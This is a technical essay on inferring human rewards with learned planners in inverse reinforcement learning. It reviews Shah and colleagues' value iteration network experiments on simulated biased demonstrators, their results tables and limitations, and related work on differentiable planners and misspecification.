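The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the actions that the demonstrator takes. If the demonstrator always steps right in some state and the network gives that step a probability of 0.64, the state adds 0.45 to the loss. If the network gives it only 0.25, the state adds 1.39. Shah and colleagues write the loss for complete policies, but note that the methods are easy to adapt to observed paths.

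The known-reward method has two steps:

1. Train the planner on the tasks with known rewards. The program holds those rewards fixed and changes θ to reduce the loss.
2. Freeze θ and fit the rewards of the remaining tasks. The program changes each unknown reward function until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's.

Shah and colleagues compare the second step to feature visualisation, a technique for studying image classifiers by running them backwards. In their experiments, 7,000 of the 8,000 observed policies had known rewards.

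When the rewards in the corridor are known to be 1 and 3, the program can explain a myopic demonstrator's step left only by changing the planner. It could still learn the wrong bias, such as the fear of stepping right described in the previous section. A mirrored corridor, with the large reward in cell 1 and the demonstrator starting in cell 5, would expose the mistake. There the myopic demonstrator steps right, towards the small reward nearby, but a planner with the wrong bias predicts a step left. The tasks with known rewards must therefore be varied enough to separate biases that predict the same behaviour in a single task.

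The near-optimal-start method needs no known rewards from the demonstrator:

1. Generate random world models and reward functions.
2. Compute the optimal policy for each.
3. Train the planner network to reproduce these policies.
4. Freeze the planner and fit initial rewards to the demonstrator's policies.
5. Starting from this planner and these rewards, adjust both together to reduce the loss on the demonstrator's policies.
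6. Return the rewards.

Stopping the program after step 4 would amount to assuming an optimal demonstrator. The program learns about the demonstrator's biases only in step 5.

Because step 4 comes first and fits the rewards to as much of the behaviour as possible, step 5 can learn only from the mismatch that remains. In the corridor, for example, step 4 can fit the short-sighted demonstrator's behaviour with a reward of about 1.1 instead of 3 at cell 7, which leaves step 5 almost nothing to correct. The method can find a bias only if the bias produces behaviour that an optimal planner would not produce under any of the candidate reward functions.

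### How the starting point keeps the planner near optimal

The loss in step 5 does not reward the planner for staying close to optimal. Shah and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared size of the network's weights (L2 regularisation, scale 0.0001), but this pulls the weights towards zero, not towards their optimal values.

In the simplified network from the previous section, rewards enter the planning loop through the product of the kernel Wᴿ and the reward map R. If both change sign, the product stays the same, and so do all the Q-values and action probabilities. The cross-entropy loss therefore stays the same too, as does the penalty, because it depends on the squared weights. In the corridor, a kernel weight of 1 with rewards of 1 and 3 has the same loss and penalty as a weight of −1 with rewards of −1 and −3.

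Only the starting point favours the true solution. To get from a weight of 1 to a weight of −1, training would have to pass through 0, where the network ignores rewards and chooses at random. With the grid's five actions, random choice gives a loss of log 5, or about 1.61, per state. If a network starts out optimal and already predicts the demonstrator better than that, its loss would first have to rise, and gradient descent with small steps does not do this. The argument does not apply to a network with random starting weights, and the next section covers the tests in which Shah and colleagues remove the optimal start. Even with the optimal start, a full network has many weights and may be able to avoid this rise in loss, so the argument gives a reason to expect the start to work but does not guarantee it.

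Filan thought initialisation a strange way to express the assumption. How strongly it holds the planner near optimal depends on how long training lasts and how large its steps are. He suggested penalising the distance from the optimal weights instead, which means minimising

L + λ ‖θ − θ_opt‖²,

where θ_opt stands for the weights of an optimal planner and λ sets how much the program trusts the assumption. Shah said that initialisation was simply the first approach he thought of, and that it seemed to work. He had not considered the penalty, but agreed that it would be easier to control and seemed better. He was less drawn to a fully Bayesian treatment, because someone would have to design a space of hypotheses for it. Filan replied that such a penalty is secretly Bayesian anyway, since it acts like a prior belief that the weights are near θ_opt.

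The two approaches are similar. When the loss is roughly quadratic, stopping gradient descent after t steps of size η has much the same effect as a penalty whose strength is proportional to 1/(ηt), so training ten times as long weakens the assumption about tenfold. But λ sets the strength of the assumption explicitly, while researchers usually choose the number of training steps for other reasons.

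Distance between weights is still an imperfect measure of distance between planners. Reordering a VIN's action channels, with the final layer adjusted to match, can change its weights a lot without changing its policy. Conversely, a small change in a single kernel weight can reverse a choice, as with the fear of stepping right. Penalizing changes in behaviour instead would avoid both problems. For example, the program could keep the simulated optimal tasks in the training data during step 5 and penalize the planner for departing from optimal behaviour on them.

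Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make the assumption explicit without learning a planner at all. Someone declares for each demonstrator k a bound εₖ on how far that demonstrator's expected total falls short of the best possible. The program keeps every reward function that respects the bound:

(best total under r) − (demonstrator k's total under r) ≤ εₖ.

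With several demonstrators, it keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all the bounds. Kim and colleagues prove that the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal for every remaining reward function if the declared bounds are correct and some demonstrator, or a mixture of them, behaves almost optimally and has a small bound. They also prove a guarantee that doesn't require a nearly optimal demonstrator, as long as the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough to rule out the wrong reward functions.

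For the myopic demonstrator in the corridor, any suboptimality bound loose enough to allow the true rewards also allows their negation. Under the true rewards, the demonstrator falls short of the best total by 19.68 − 8.1 = 11.58. Under the negated rewards, the same behaviour earns −8.1, while staying in cell 3 earns 0, so the shortfall is only 8.1. Kim and colleagues rescale rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which does not change this conclusion. A second demonstrator who walks to cell 7 and has a tight bound would rule out the negation. No number of demonstrators can rule out a reward function that is the same everywhere, so Kim and colleagues need further conditions to exclude it.

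### Where known rewards could come from

Shah told Filan that the known-reward method is unrealistic but useful for intuition. It is often obvious roughly what people want, but the method needs a numerical reward for every state.

Filan suggested borrowing a design from experimental economics, in which researchers pay people in lottery tickets. Money is a poor measure of reward because a second $100 usually means less to a person than the first. If each ticket instead adds one percentage point to the chance of winning a fixed prize, someone who maximises expected utility values two tickets exactly twice as much as one, regardless of how they value money. The experimenter therefore knows the tickets' relative values. Filan added that the supply of tickets is limited because the chance of winning cannot exceed 100%.

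In practice, people often do not treat tickets this way. If they did, they would be risk neutral, caring only about the expected number of tickets. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, paid one group in tickets and another in money, and found larger departures from risk neutrality in the group paid in tickets. But *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, which used a deliberately bare design, reports a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. More recently, Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, found that fewer than half of their participants behaved as if risk neutral, with the share depending on the task. Participants' choices did not differ significantly from those in experiments without the procedure.

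These results do not necessarily rule out the known-reward method, which is meant to learn how people depart from optimal choice. If participants want tickets and choose badly, the network can learn the error. But a participant who turns down a gamble with more expected tickets may be making a mistake or may dislike gambling. The experimenter has to decide which before training begins, so the data meant to solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified are still subject to it.

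Competitive games are another source. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis servers by Anderson and colleagues (2025) that sets the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given that reward and some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, their choices of direction reveal how they think each kind of serve affects their chances of winning. But few everyday activities have such a clear score, and a planner learned from tennis would help elsewhere only if the same person planned the same way off the court.

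*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists several projects that used human behaviour on tasks with known rewards to estimate only a few parameters of an otherwise fixed planner, such as how noisy people's choices are or what they believe about the effects of their actions. Milliken and Hollinger (2017), for example, estimated people's expertise in a driving task while knowing little more about the reward than that hitting obstacles is bad. A planner network has to learn far more from its labels than a model with one or two unknown parameters does. Schwarzer and colleagues predict rewards directly from behaviour, and they took their training rewards from simulators. They leave open how to estimate such rewards from sparse annotations, stated preferences or facial expressions.

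Wrong labels would be hard to notice. Economists often assume the reward of one action in each state to work out the others. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is false, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while giving the wrong rewards and wrong predictions for new conditions. The known-reward method runs a similar risk. Suppose a student enjoys working close to a deadline but is labelled as wanting to start papers early. The network would fit the late starts by learning a tendency to procrastinate. In later tasks, the program would treat the student's real preference as an error and correct for it.

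## Tests on simulated demonstrators with known biases

Simulation avoids the labelling problem because whoever writes the demonstrator also chooses its rewards. Shah and colleagues tested both training methods on simulated demonstrators so they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones. They hypothesized that a program that learns how the demonstrator plans would infer the rewards more accurately than one that assumes a particular wrong planner.

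### The grids and the demonstrators

Each task was a random 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares had a non-zero reward. The demonstrator could reach all seven from the start, and walls filled at most half of the grid. Schwarzer and colleagues later re-ran the benchmark with as much of the original code as possible. They report that the demonstrator started in the centre, moves slipped with probability 0.2, each move reduced the reward by 0.01, and the discount factor was 0.95.

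The program receives the demonstrator's complete policy, which specifies what the demonstrator would do on every square, not just along one path. It can assign any reward to any square, and its input doesn't indicate that only seven squares matter.

Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of demonstrator, one optimal and five with the biases described earlier: naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, myopia, overconfidence and underconfidence. Each kind had a noise-free and a noisy version, making twelve conditions, each run with ten random seeds. The noise-free version always takes an action with the highest Q-value according to its own, possibly biased, planning. The noisy version applies the Boltzmann rule to the same Q-values, so the noisy overconfident demonstrator overrates its chances and also makes random mistakes. The noisy optimal demonstrator is the Boltzmann-rational one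 that much of IRL assumes.

The planner was the VIN with 10 iterations, which Shah thought was too shallow for exact planning. Tamar and colleagues had increased the number of iterations in proportion to the size of the grid, so that information could travel from the goal to every square. The program's data also include the demonstrator's actions on squares close to each reward, which should reduce the effect of having too few iterations.

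### What the score measures

Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward function by planning optimally for it and measuring how much true reward the resulting policy earned. Percent reward is that amount as a percentage of the maximum possible. They did not use the learned planner in this step because it models the demonstrator's errors, which a helper should not repeat. Staying on an empty square scores 0, and a policy that heads for penalties scores less than 0.

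For example, suppose the true rewards in the seven-cell corridor are 1 at cell 1 and 3 at cell 7, and a program estimates the first correctly. If it estimates the second at 1.2, a helper that starts in cell 3 and plans with these estimates goes left and scores 41%. If it estimates the second at 1.3, or even 300, the helper goes right and scores 100%.

Filan called this a stringent standard. Shah replied that it was stringent in some ways and not in others, since what mattered most was finding the square with the highest reward. This is partly because of the discount factor, which makes staying on a square indefinitely worth 20 times its reward, while crossing it once on the way to another square is worth at most the reward itself. Distance matters less, since a reward 14 steps from the start is worth going to if it is about twice as large as one next to the start, ignoring slips, walls and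 the penalty for moving. Smaller rewards still matter, because a helper can collect one on its way or settle for one nearby.

The score can therefore be high even when the inferred reward function has large errors elsewhere. If a new wall blocked the best square, the helper would need accurate estimates of how the remaining squares compare, and percent reward is a poor measure of that accuracy.

### Giving every method the same network

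The learned planner differs from ordinary IRL in two ways. It learns the demonstrator's bias instead of assuming it, and it is a network that only approximates planning, whereas ordinary IRL can compute optimal or Boltzmann-rational choice exactly. If the learned planner lost a direct comparison, it would be unclear whether learning the bias was a bad idea or the network was a poor planner.

Shah and colleagues therefore used a VIN for the assumed planners too. To assume optimality, they trained the network on simulated optimal demonstrators, froze it, and used it to infer rewards from the biased demonstrator's behaviour. To assume Boltzmann rationality, they trained it on simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrators instead. All the methods then have the same kind of approximation error, and differ only in whether the planner learned from the biased demonstrator or from a standard one. Shah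 told Filan that anyone who wanted to assume Boltzmann rationality would do better without the network. The experiment thus compares learning a planner with assuming one, and does not rank the methods as people would use them in practice.

This design makes some of the results predictable. When the demonstrator is optimal, the known-reward method and the assumption of optimality are almost the same procedure, since both train a network on optimal policies with known rewards and then infer new rewards through it. The same is true of the known-reward method and the Boltzmann assumption when the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. In both cases the two scores differ by less than a point, as expected, so the match is a check on the experiment and not evidence for learning. The near-optimal-start method isn't guaranteed to match in this way, because it is given none of the demonstrator's rewards.

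### The main results

Averaged over the twelve demonstrators, assuming optimality yielded 67.0% of the possible reward and assuming Boltzmann rationality yielded 79.7%. The near-optimal-start method yielded 86.4% and the known-reward method 89.5%. Most of the individual figures have a reported uncertainty of 1 to 3 percentage points.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Known-reward method | Near-optimal-start method |
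|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Optimal with noise (Boltzmann-rational) | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident with noise | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |

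The averages support the hypothesis, but they combine errors from bias and noise, and most of the difference comes from noise. On the six noise-free demonstrators, five of which are biased, assuming optimality earned 86.6% on average, the same as the known-reward method. The near-optimal-start method earned 87.0%, so learning the planner gained almost nothing. On the six noisy demonstrators, the average for assuming optimality fell to 47.4%, while the near-optimal-start method earned 85.8% and the known-reward method about 92%.

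The assumption of optimality did better than the Boltzmann assumption on every noise-free demonstrator and worse on every noisy one. Someone who knew whether each demonstrator was noisy, but not what its bias was, could therefore have picked the better assumption each time and averaged 85.7%. The near-optimal-start method averaged less than a point more than that, and was within 2.5 points of the better assumption for every demonstrator. Its main achievement was to work without information about the noise. That is useful, but a planner with an adjustable amount of noise might achieve much of the same benefit without a network. Evans and colleagues had already inferred a noise parameter together with the preferences.

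The last stage of the near-optimal-start method trains the planner and rewards jointly. Without it, the method reduces to assuming optimality, so this stage accounts for the rise from 67.0% to 86.4%. Nearly all of the rise comes from the noisy demonstrators. Once the program has fitted the initial rewards, a noise-free bias may leave the planner very little to learn from, whereas rewards alone cannot easily explain random mistakes.

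### Why the wrong assumption sometimes works

Assuming optimality worked well even for demonstrators who were not optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a biased demonstrator often still ends up at the best square, which is enough for the program to locate it. Percent reward depends almost entirely on locating that square. Myopia is the bias most likely to keep a demonstrator away from it, and the myopic demonstrator had the lowest score of the noise-free group under the optimality assumption, at 82.8%.

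Inference under the Boltzmann assumption earned only 74.6% on average on the noise-free demonstrators, probably because it treats consistent choices as strong preferences. In the corridor, the six-iteration planner gives a step right from cell 3 a value 0.95 higher than a step left. A noise-free demonstrator with this planner steps right every time. A Boltzmann planner with β = 1 would need a margin of about 4.6 to make the step right even 99 times as likely as the step left. Other squares require a similar margin however close the choice really was, so the program has to distort the rewards to fit them all.

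The assumption of optimality's fall to 8.5% on the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is harder to explain. A planner trained on noise-free choices spreads its probability over several actions only when they are almost tied. To match a noisy demonstrator, the program may therefore infer rewards that make most actions about equally good, so that the best square no longer stands out. But the same should apply to the noisy underconfident demonstrator, which sees even less difference between directions because it expects to slip so often. The assumption earned 86.7% there, almost as much as without noise. Shah and colleagues write that the assumption does badly when the demonstrator has any noise, and do not discuss this exception. The network's approximation error is unlikely to be the cause, since an exact planner produces the same pattern.

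### When known rewards help

Shah had expected known rewards to help a lot. He told Filan that they give the program some ground truth about the biases, with no impossibility result to work around. But the known-reward method averaged only 3 points higher than the near-optimal-start method and scored lower on six of the twelve demonstrators.

Two demonstrators account for all of that lead. On the noisy naive discounter, the known-reward method earned 98.5% and the near-optimal-start method 75.8%. On the noisy sophisticated discounter, the figures were 98.8% and 77.0%. Over the other ten demonstrators, the known-reward method averaged 87.7%, slightly below the near-optimal-start method at 88.4% and about level with the better of the two fixed assumptions at 87.6%. The clearest evidence that a program can learn a systematic bias and benefit from doing so therefore comes from hyperbolic discounting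 combined with noise.

Noise probably matters here because it reveals more of the demonstrator's planning. A noise-free policy shows only which action has the highest Q-value, but under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio between two action probabilities also shows how far apart their Q-values are. If a demonstrator discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, a single reward of 1 counts as 0.5 from one step away and 0.17 from five. A noise-free demonstrator walks towards the reward from both places, as an optimal one would. A noisy demonstrator's choices also show how strongly the reward attracts it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 would then estimate the reward at 0.53 from the choices made one step away and at 0.22 from those made five steps away. No single reward fits both, so a program with the wrong planner has to distort the reward map to fit the choices.

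When the rewards are known, the program can correctly attribute this distortion to the planner. Without them, the near-optimal-start method apparently learned that the demonstrator was noisy but not how the demonstrator discounted future rewards. It scored 75.8% on the noisy naive discounter, close to the 77.3% for the Boltzmann assumption.

These two results are surprising because a VIN that uses the same kernels in every iteration cannot represent hyperbolic discounting exactly, yet the scores of 98.5% and 98.8% are the highest of any VIN-based method. The known-reward method did better on these discounters than on the optimal demonstrator, where it earned 86.9%. A rough model of the discounting may be enough to locate the best square, and the noisy policies may contain more information about where it is. Shah and colleagues do not offer an explanation.

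Overconfidence had the opposite effect, with the known-reward method earning 82.1% on the noise-free overconfident demonstrator, less than the 87.5% from assuming optimality. With noise it earned 79.2%, against 84.1% for the Boltzmann assumption and 86.3% for the near-optimal-start method. Although the network was trained on 7,000 overconfident policies with their true rewards, it was a less useful planner than one trained on demonstrators without the bias.

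Shah and colleagues think the starting point explains why known rewards do not always help. The near-optimal-start method begins with a network that already plans well, because it has trained on 7,000 simulated optimal policies in addition to the demonstrator's own. The known-reward method does not use this start, even though most of the simulated demonstrators are close to optimal. Comparing the two methods therefore does not isolate the benefit of known rewards. A natural combination would start from the optimal network and then train it on the tasks with known rewards, but Shah and colleagues report no variant that does this.

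### Removing the optimal start

Shah and colleagues also removed parts of the near-optimal-start method to see which ones mattered. In one variant, they left out the optimal start and trained the planner and rewards together from the beginning. In another, they kept the optimal start but alternated between training the planner and training the rewards. In the final variant, they made both changes.

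| Variant | Average percent reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal start, joint training | 86.4 |
| Optimal start, alternating training | 85.0 |
| No optimal start, joint training | 2.6 |
| No optimal start, alternating training | −3.9 |

Starting from an optimal planner is essential, but the choice between joint and alternating training makes little difference. Joint training scored higher on ten of the twelve demonstrators. On the other two, the noisy discounters, alternating training scored 82.5% and 80.1%, several points more than joint training and also more than either fixed assumption.

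The paper is not entirely consistent about which version of the near-optimal-start method it describes. It defines the method as training jointly, but the 86.2% its text reports on the optimal demonstrator is the table's figure for alternating training. The paper also reports that the learning methods beat both assumptions on the noisy discounters. That is true with alternating training, but with joint training the near-optimal-start method does slightly worse than the Boltzmann assumption on the noisy naive discounter.

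The table gives the same result, 2.6 ± 3.7, for joint training without the optimal start on all twelve demonstrators. Twelve separate measurements are very unlikely to agree exactly, so the individual entries may contain an error. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, because alternating training without the optimal start scored below zero on every demonstrator, from −0.8% to −8.7%.

Scores near zero are consistent with inferred rewards that are unrelated to the true ones. Shah told Filan that the true rewards were fairly symmetric around zero, so optimising a random reward function should earn about zero on average. He described the rewards inferred without the optimal start as "pretty arbitrary".

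Training seems to have found one of the many false explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows, other than the exact negatives of the true rewards. If each run had learned either the true rewards or their negatives, it would have scored near 86% or −86%, because a run uses one planner for all its grids. The average over ten runs could also have been near zero, but with an uncertainty of about 27 points, and the reported uncertainties are below 5.

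### Accurate predictions from wrong rewards

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each planner and its inferred rewards together predicted the demonstrator's actions on new grids with the same rewards but walls in different places. Accuracy was modest throughout, partly because a square often has several equally good actions. If the goal lies to the north-east, for instance, a step north may be just as good as a step east, and the program cannot reliably predict which one the demonstrator will take.

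| Method, on the optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted correctly (%) | Percent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed Boltzmann | 59.8 | 73.9 |
| Assumed optimal | 61.3 | 87.3 |
| Known-reward method | 62.0 | 86.9 |
| Near-optimal-start method | 63.6 | 88.5 |
| Joint training without the optimal start | 72.4 | 2.6 |

Joint training without the optimal start predicted each of the twelve demonstrators more accurately than the other methods did, averaging 69% against 61% for the near-optimal-start method, but it recovered almost none of the reward. Predictive accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which of these methods would recover the reward.

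The likely reason is that, unless the planner starts out optimal, nothing ties the numbers in the reward map to what the demonstrator wants. The program can put any number on any square, with no penalty for large or scattered values, and the planner adjusts to them during training. The map and planner only have to reproduce the behaviour together, so the map can encode the demonstrator's policy in a form that only this planner can decode. Starting from an optimal planner forces the numbers to work more like rewards, with some loss of accuracy.

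Testing on new walls does not reveal the problem, because the planner still receives the reward map that was fitted along with it. The reversed explanation would also always pass such a test. A better test would give the planner a new, known reward function and compare its predictions with the demonstrator's behavior under that function. A planner that had learned to decode its own reward maps would probably fail. But this test requires known rewards, which the near-optimal-start method was meant to avoid needing.

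Methods with similar accuracy in predicting actions can also differ greatly in percent reward. On the noisy naive discounter, the known-reward method predicted 60.4% of actions correctly and the near-optimal-start method 60.5%, but their percent rewards were 98.5% and 75.8%. On the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the two fixed assumptions were less than 4 points apart in accuracy but 82 points apart in percent reward. An exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, although the rewards inferred with it were nearly perfect.

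Researchers have since found a weaker version of this gap in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of different quality.

With real people there is no true reward function to compute percent reward from, so predictive accuracy is often the easiest to measure. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

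## Learned planners against exact planners, with right and wrong bias models

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning how the demonstrator plans brings some benefit, but that a neural network plans so much less accurately than an exact algorithm that the loss is much larger than the gain. Their evidence is a single comparison, in which they replaced the VIN with soft value iteration (the exact algorithm with a smooth approximation in place of the maximum) and inferred the rewards of the optimal demonstrator. Planning with those rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-reward method and 86.2% for the near-optimal-start method with alternating training. With joint training, the near-optimal-start method earned 88.5%, which is a little under 10 points below soft value iteration.

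An optimal demonstrator is also the least favourable case for a learned planner, because there is no bias to learn and an exact planner that assumes optimality already models it correctly. The paper's appendix gives the exact planner's results for the other eleven demonstrators, and those results support a narrower conclusion.

### The exact planner on all twelve demonstrators

| Demonstrator | Exact planner, assumed optimal | VIN, assumed optimal | Known-reward method | Near-optimal-start method |
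|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 87.3 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Myopic | 87.5 | 82.8 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Average of the six without noise | 95.8 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Average of the six with noise | 48.1 | 47.4 | 92.5 | 85.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 71.9 | 67.0 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

The averages for the two groups of six are plain means of the published figures. The exact planner and the VIN trained on optimal demonstrators make essentially the same assumption, so the difference between them measures only the loss from approximation. Without noise, the loss is about 9 points, and neither learning method recovered it on any of the six demonstrators. With noise, it is less than a point. Both planners do well on the noisy underconfident demonstrator (92.1% and 86.7%) but fail on the Boltzmann-rational one (8.7% and 8.5%), because computing the plan exactly does not help when the assumption behind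 it is wrong.

The claim that the loss is much larger than the gain therefore holds only for demonstrators who never make random mistakes. Across all twelve demonstrators, the known-reward method earned almost 18 points more than the exact planner. The exact planner would be the better choice in advance only if fewer than about one in six demonstrators were noisy.

Systematic bias, which the learned planners were meant to capture, barely reduced the exact planner's reward. On the five biased demonstrators without noise, the exact planner averaged 95.3% of the maximum reward while assuming they had no bias. A perfect model of each bias could have added at most 4.7 points, more than half of that from the myopic demonstrator. Percent reward depends mostly on finding the best square, so a method that models biases could show almost no advantage on this benchmark.

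### The comparisons that are missing

The only exact planner Shah and colleagues ran assumed that the demonstrator was optimal. They did not run an exact Boltzmann-rational planner, which would probably have done much better on the noisy demonstrators, or an exact planner with the demonstrator's actual bias. Both look feasible, because they made the biased demonstrators by modifying value iteration, and a smooth maximum should make most of the modified algorithms differentiable too.

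The performance lost by learning a planner would be best measured against an exact planner with the correct bias, which is the upper bound. On the noisy hyperbolic discounters, this loss must be small, because the known-reward method came within 1.5 points of the maximum. But the same architecture and training method fell 13 points short of the maximum on the optimal demonstrator. The loss from approximation evidently varies even with the same VIN, and may depend on how informative the demonstrator's choices are.

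Shah and colleagues also do not test an exact planner that assumes a specific but wrong bias, such as myopia when the demonstrator is overconfident. They warn against such mistakes with their example of the student's deleted draft, but they do not measure the harm.

### Where the network goes wrong

The most obvious source of error is the network's limited depth. With ten iterations, an accurate kernel carries a reward's influence at most nine steps. On an empty 14 × 14 grid, about 46% of all pairs of squares are further apart than that, and walls make many routes longer. If two rewards are 20 steps apart, no square is within nine steps of both, so the network cannot directly compare them on any square. A program has to make that comparison to find the best square.

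Walls cause a different error, because a VIN lets some value leak through them. Suppose a demonstrator stands beside a wall with a large reward just behind it, and walks away to go round the wall. A leaky planner predicts a step towards the wall, so the program has to lower its estimate of the reward to explain the detour. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques (2021) reduced this leak by learning separately how the agent moves and which actions are possible on each square. With this change, the share of positions where some forbidden move scored as high as a permitted one fell from about a quarter to 1.6%, and the share of successful trips on 15 × 15 mazes rose from 76% to 99%.

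Some of the error also varies between training runs. On the optimal demonstrator, the reported uncertainty is 1.6 points for the known-reward method and 0.1 for the exact planner, which needs no training.

The search for rewards may add a further error. The planner trains on reward maps with seven non-zero squares, but the program then searches every possible map for one that reproduces the behaviour. It may choose a map unlike any in the training data, for which the network outputs the right actions without planning sensibly. Exact value iteration avoids this error because it works equally well on every map.

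Shah and colleagues did not measure how much each source contributes. They could have isolated the effect of depth by stopping exact value iteration after ten iterations.

### Whether later planners remove the error

Simply adding layers to a VIN does not work well, because the gradient tends to vanish or explode on the way back. *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds connections that carry values past several layers at once. During training, some modules also follow partly random actions instead of always taking the best one, so that gradients reach more of the grid. A gate then discards the resulting values wherever the ordinary update gives a higher one. These networks train successfully with up to 300 layers.

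The 5,000-layer network of Wang and colleagues also changes the kernels. A small additional network takes the map around each square as input and produces a separate kernel for that square, so a step towards a wall and a step towards open ground can have different effects. During training, the loss applies to the last layer and to intermediate layers, starting from the layer whose number equals the length of the shortest path. On 35 × 35 mazes with shortest paths of 200 to 300 steps, the original VIN never reached the goal. The Highway VIN reached it in 54% of cases and the new design, with 600 layers, in 99.8%. On 100 × 100 mazes with paths of 1,200 to 1,800 steps, the 5,000-layer version reached the goal in 89% of cases. Depth alone should therefore no longer be an obstacle on a 14 × 14 grid.

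However, a network that navigates better does not always model a biased person better. Separate kernels would let a network represent overconfidence that appears only on icy ground. But to keep training stable, Wang and colleagues force the weights of each kernel to sum to one. The total weight on future values therefore cannot shrink, so the kernels cannot learn a lower discount factor, which is one of the two ways to represent myopia. Their loss also requires the length of the shortest path to a goal, but a grid with seven rewards has no single goal, and a biased demonstrator may not take the shortest path to any reward.

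Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, avoid sending gradients through the layers at all. Once value iteration has converged, another round changes nothing, so the final values satisfy V = f(V, r), where f is one round of the update. Differentiating both sides gives

dV/dr = (I − ∂f/∂V)⁻¹ ∂f/∂r,

where I is the identity matrix. This formula needs only the final values. For a demonstrator who stays on one square forever, V = r + 0.9V, and the derivative is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Ten ordinary iterations would give 6.5. The cost of computing the gradient no longer depends on the length of the plan.

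This did not help the plain VIN. On a simulated robot arm, its average success rate fell from 89.7% to 80.5%, while that of a gated planner rose from 79.7% to 97.3%. Zhao and colleagues also found that performance drops with only about ten iterations, the number Shah and colleagues used, because the formula assumes that the values have converged. A planner that must converge also cannot represent a sharp planning horizon, such as that of the demonstrator in the corridor, who stops after four iterations.

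All these experiments measure whether a network reaches a goal after training on good routes, so the scores do not establish how well it would recover rewards from someone who plans badly. VINs have had some use in reward inference outside the study of biases. Wang and colleagues cite Pflueger, Agha and Sukhatme (2019), who applied a soft VIN to IRL for planetary rovers.

A more recent planner, *ViterbiPlanNet* (2026), predicts the steps of tasks shown in instructional videos. It uses a smoothed version of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best-scoring sequence of states. The planning layer has fixed transition probabilities and no trained parameters, so only the network that scores each action from the video is trained. A reward-inference program built this way would avoid the errors of a trained planner, but someone would have to specify the demonstrator's bias in advance, as with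 soft value iteration.

### When a wrong model does no harm

Even a much better network would not match a person exactly, so it matters how far an error in the planner distorts the inferred rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives precise conditions under which such an error is harmless. Let f be the assumed planner and g the demonstrator's own, with the world model fixed. Given unlimited data, the program finds a reward function r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r), where r is the true reward function. The mismatch is harmless if r̂ and r always have the same optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, always rank all policies in the same order.

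A program that assumes the wrong noise level can still infer rewards that rank policies correctly. If a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has β = 2 and the program assumes β = 1, the program infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, and doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, for the standard planners, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. They measure distance on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and they regard 0.5 as very large.

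To see why in the corridor, suppose the program assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and considers a reward function with three extra terms: 900 for stepping into cell 1, −100 for each turn of staying there, and −1,000 for stepping out. A demonstrator who steps in and straight out again gets 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 from these terms. One who stays forever gets 900 − 0.9 × 100/(1 − 0.9), which is also 0. At this discount factor the extra terms do not affect behaviour, so the program has no evidence against them. But if the true discount factor is 0.91, staying forever gets 900 − 0.91 × 100/(1 − 0.91), or about −111. The actual reward of 1 per turn adds only about 11, so a helper that plans with the correct discount factor and this reward function would avoid cell 1.

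Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect if rewards can depend on where a step lands. In the earlier example, a step east succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips north or south with probability 0.1 each. With those probabilities, a bonus of 100 for success and a penalty of 800 for slipping north cancel. If the true probabilities are 0.81 and 0.095, the bonus and penalty together add 5 on average.

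For the VIN, an error in the scale of its final layer U, which sets the noise, is harmless in theory, but there is no guarantee for even a small error in the discounted transition probabilities Wⱽ. In practice, the danger depends on which reward functions the program can choose from. Both examples need huge rewards that almost cancel and that depend on the step taken. Shah and colleagues allowed rewards to depend only on the square, which rules out both examples. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions could avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward function still satisfies the restrictions. Their distance is also stricter than percent reward, because it compares the ranking of all policies and not just the best one.

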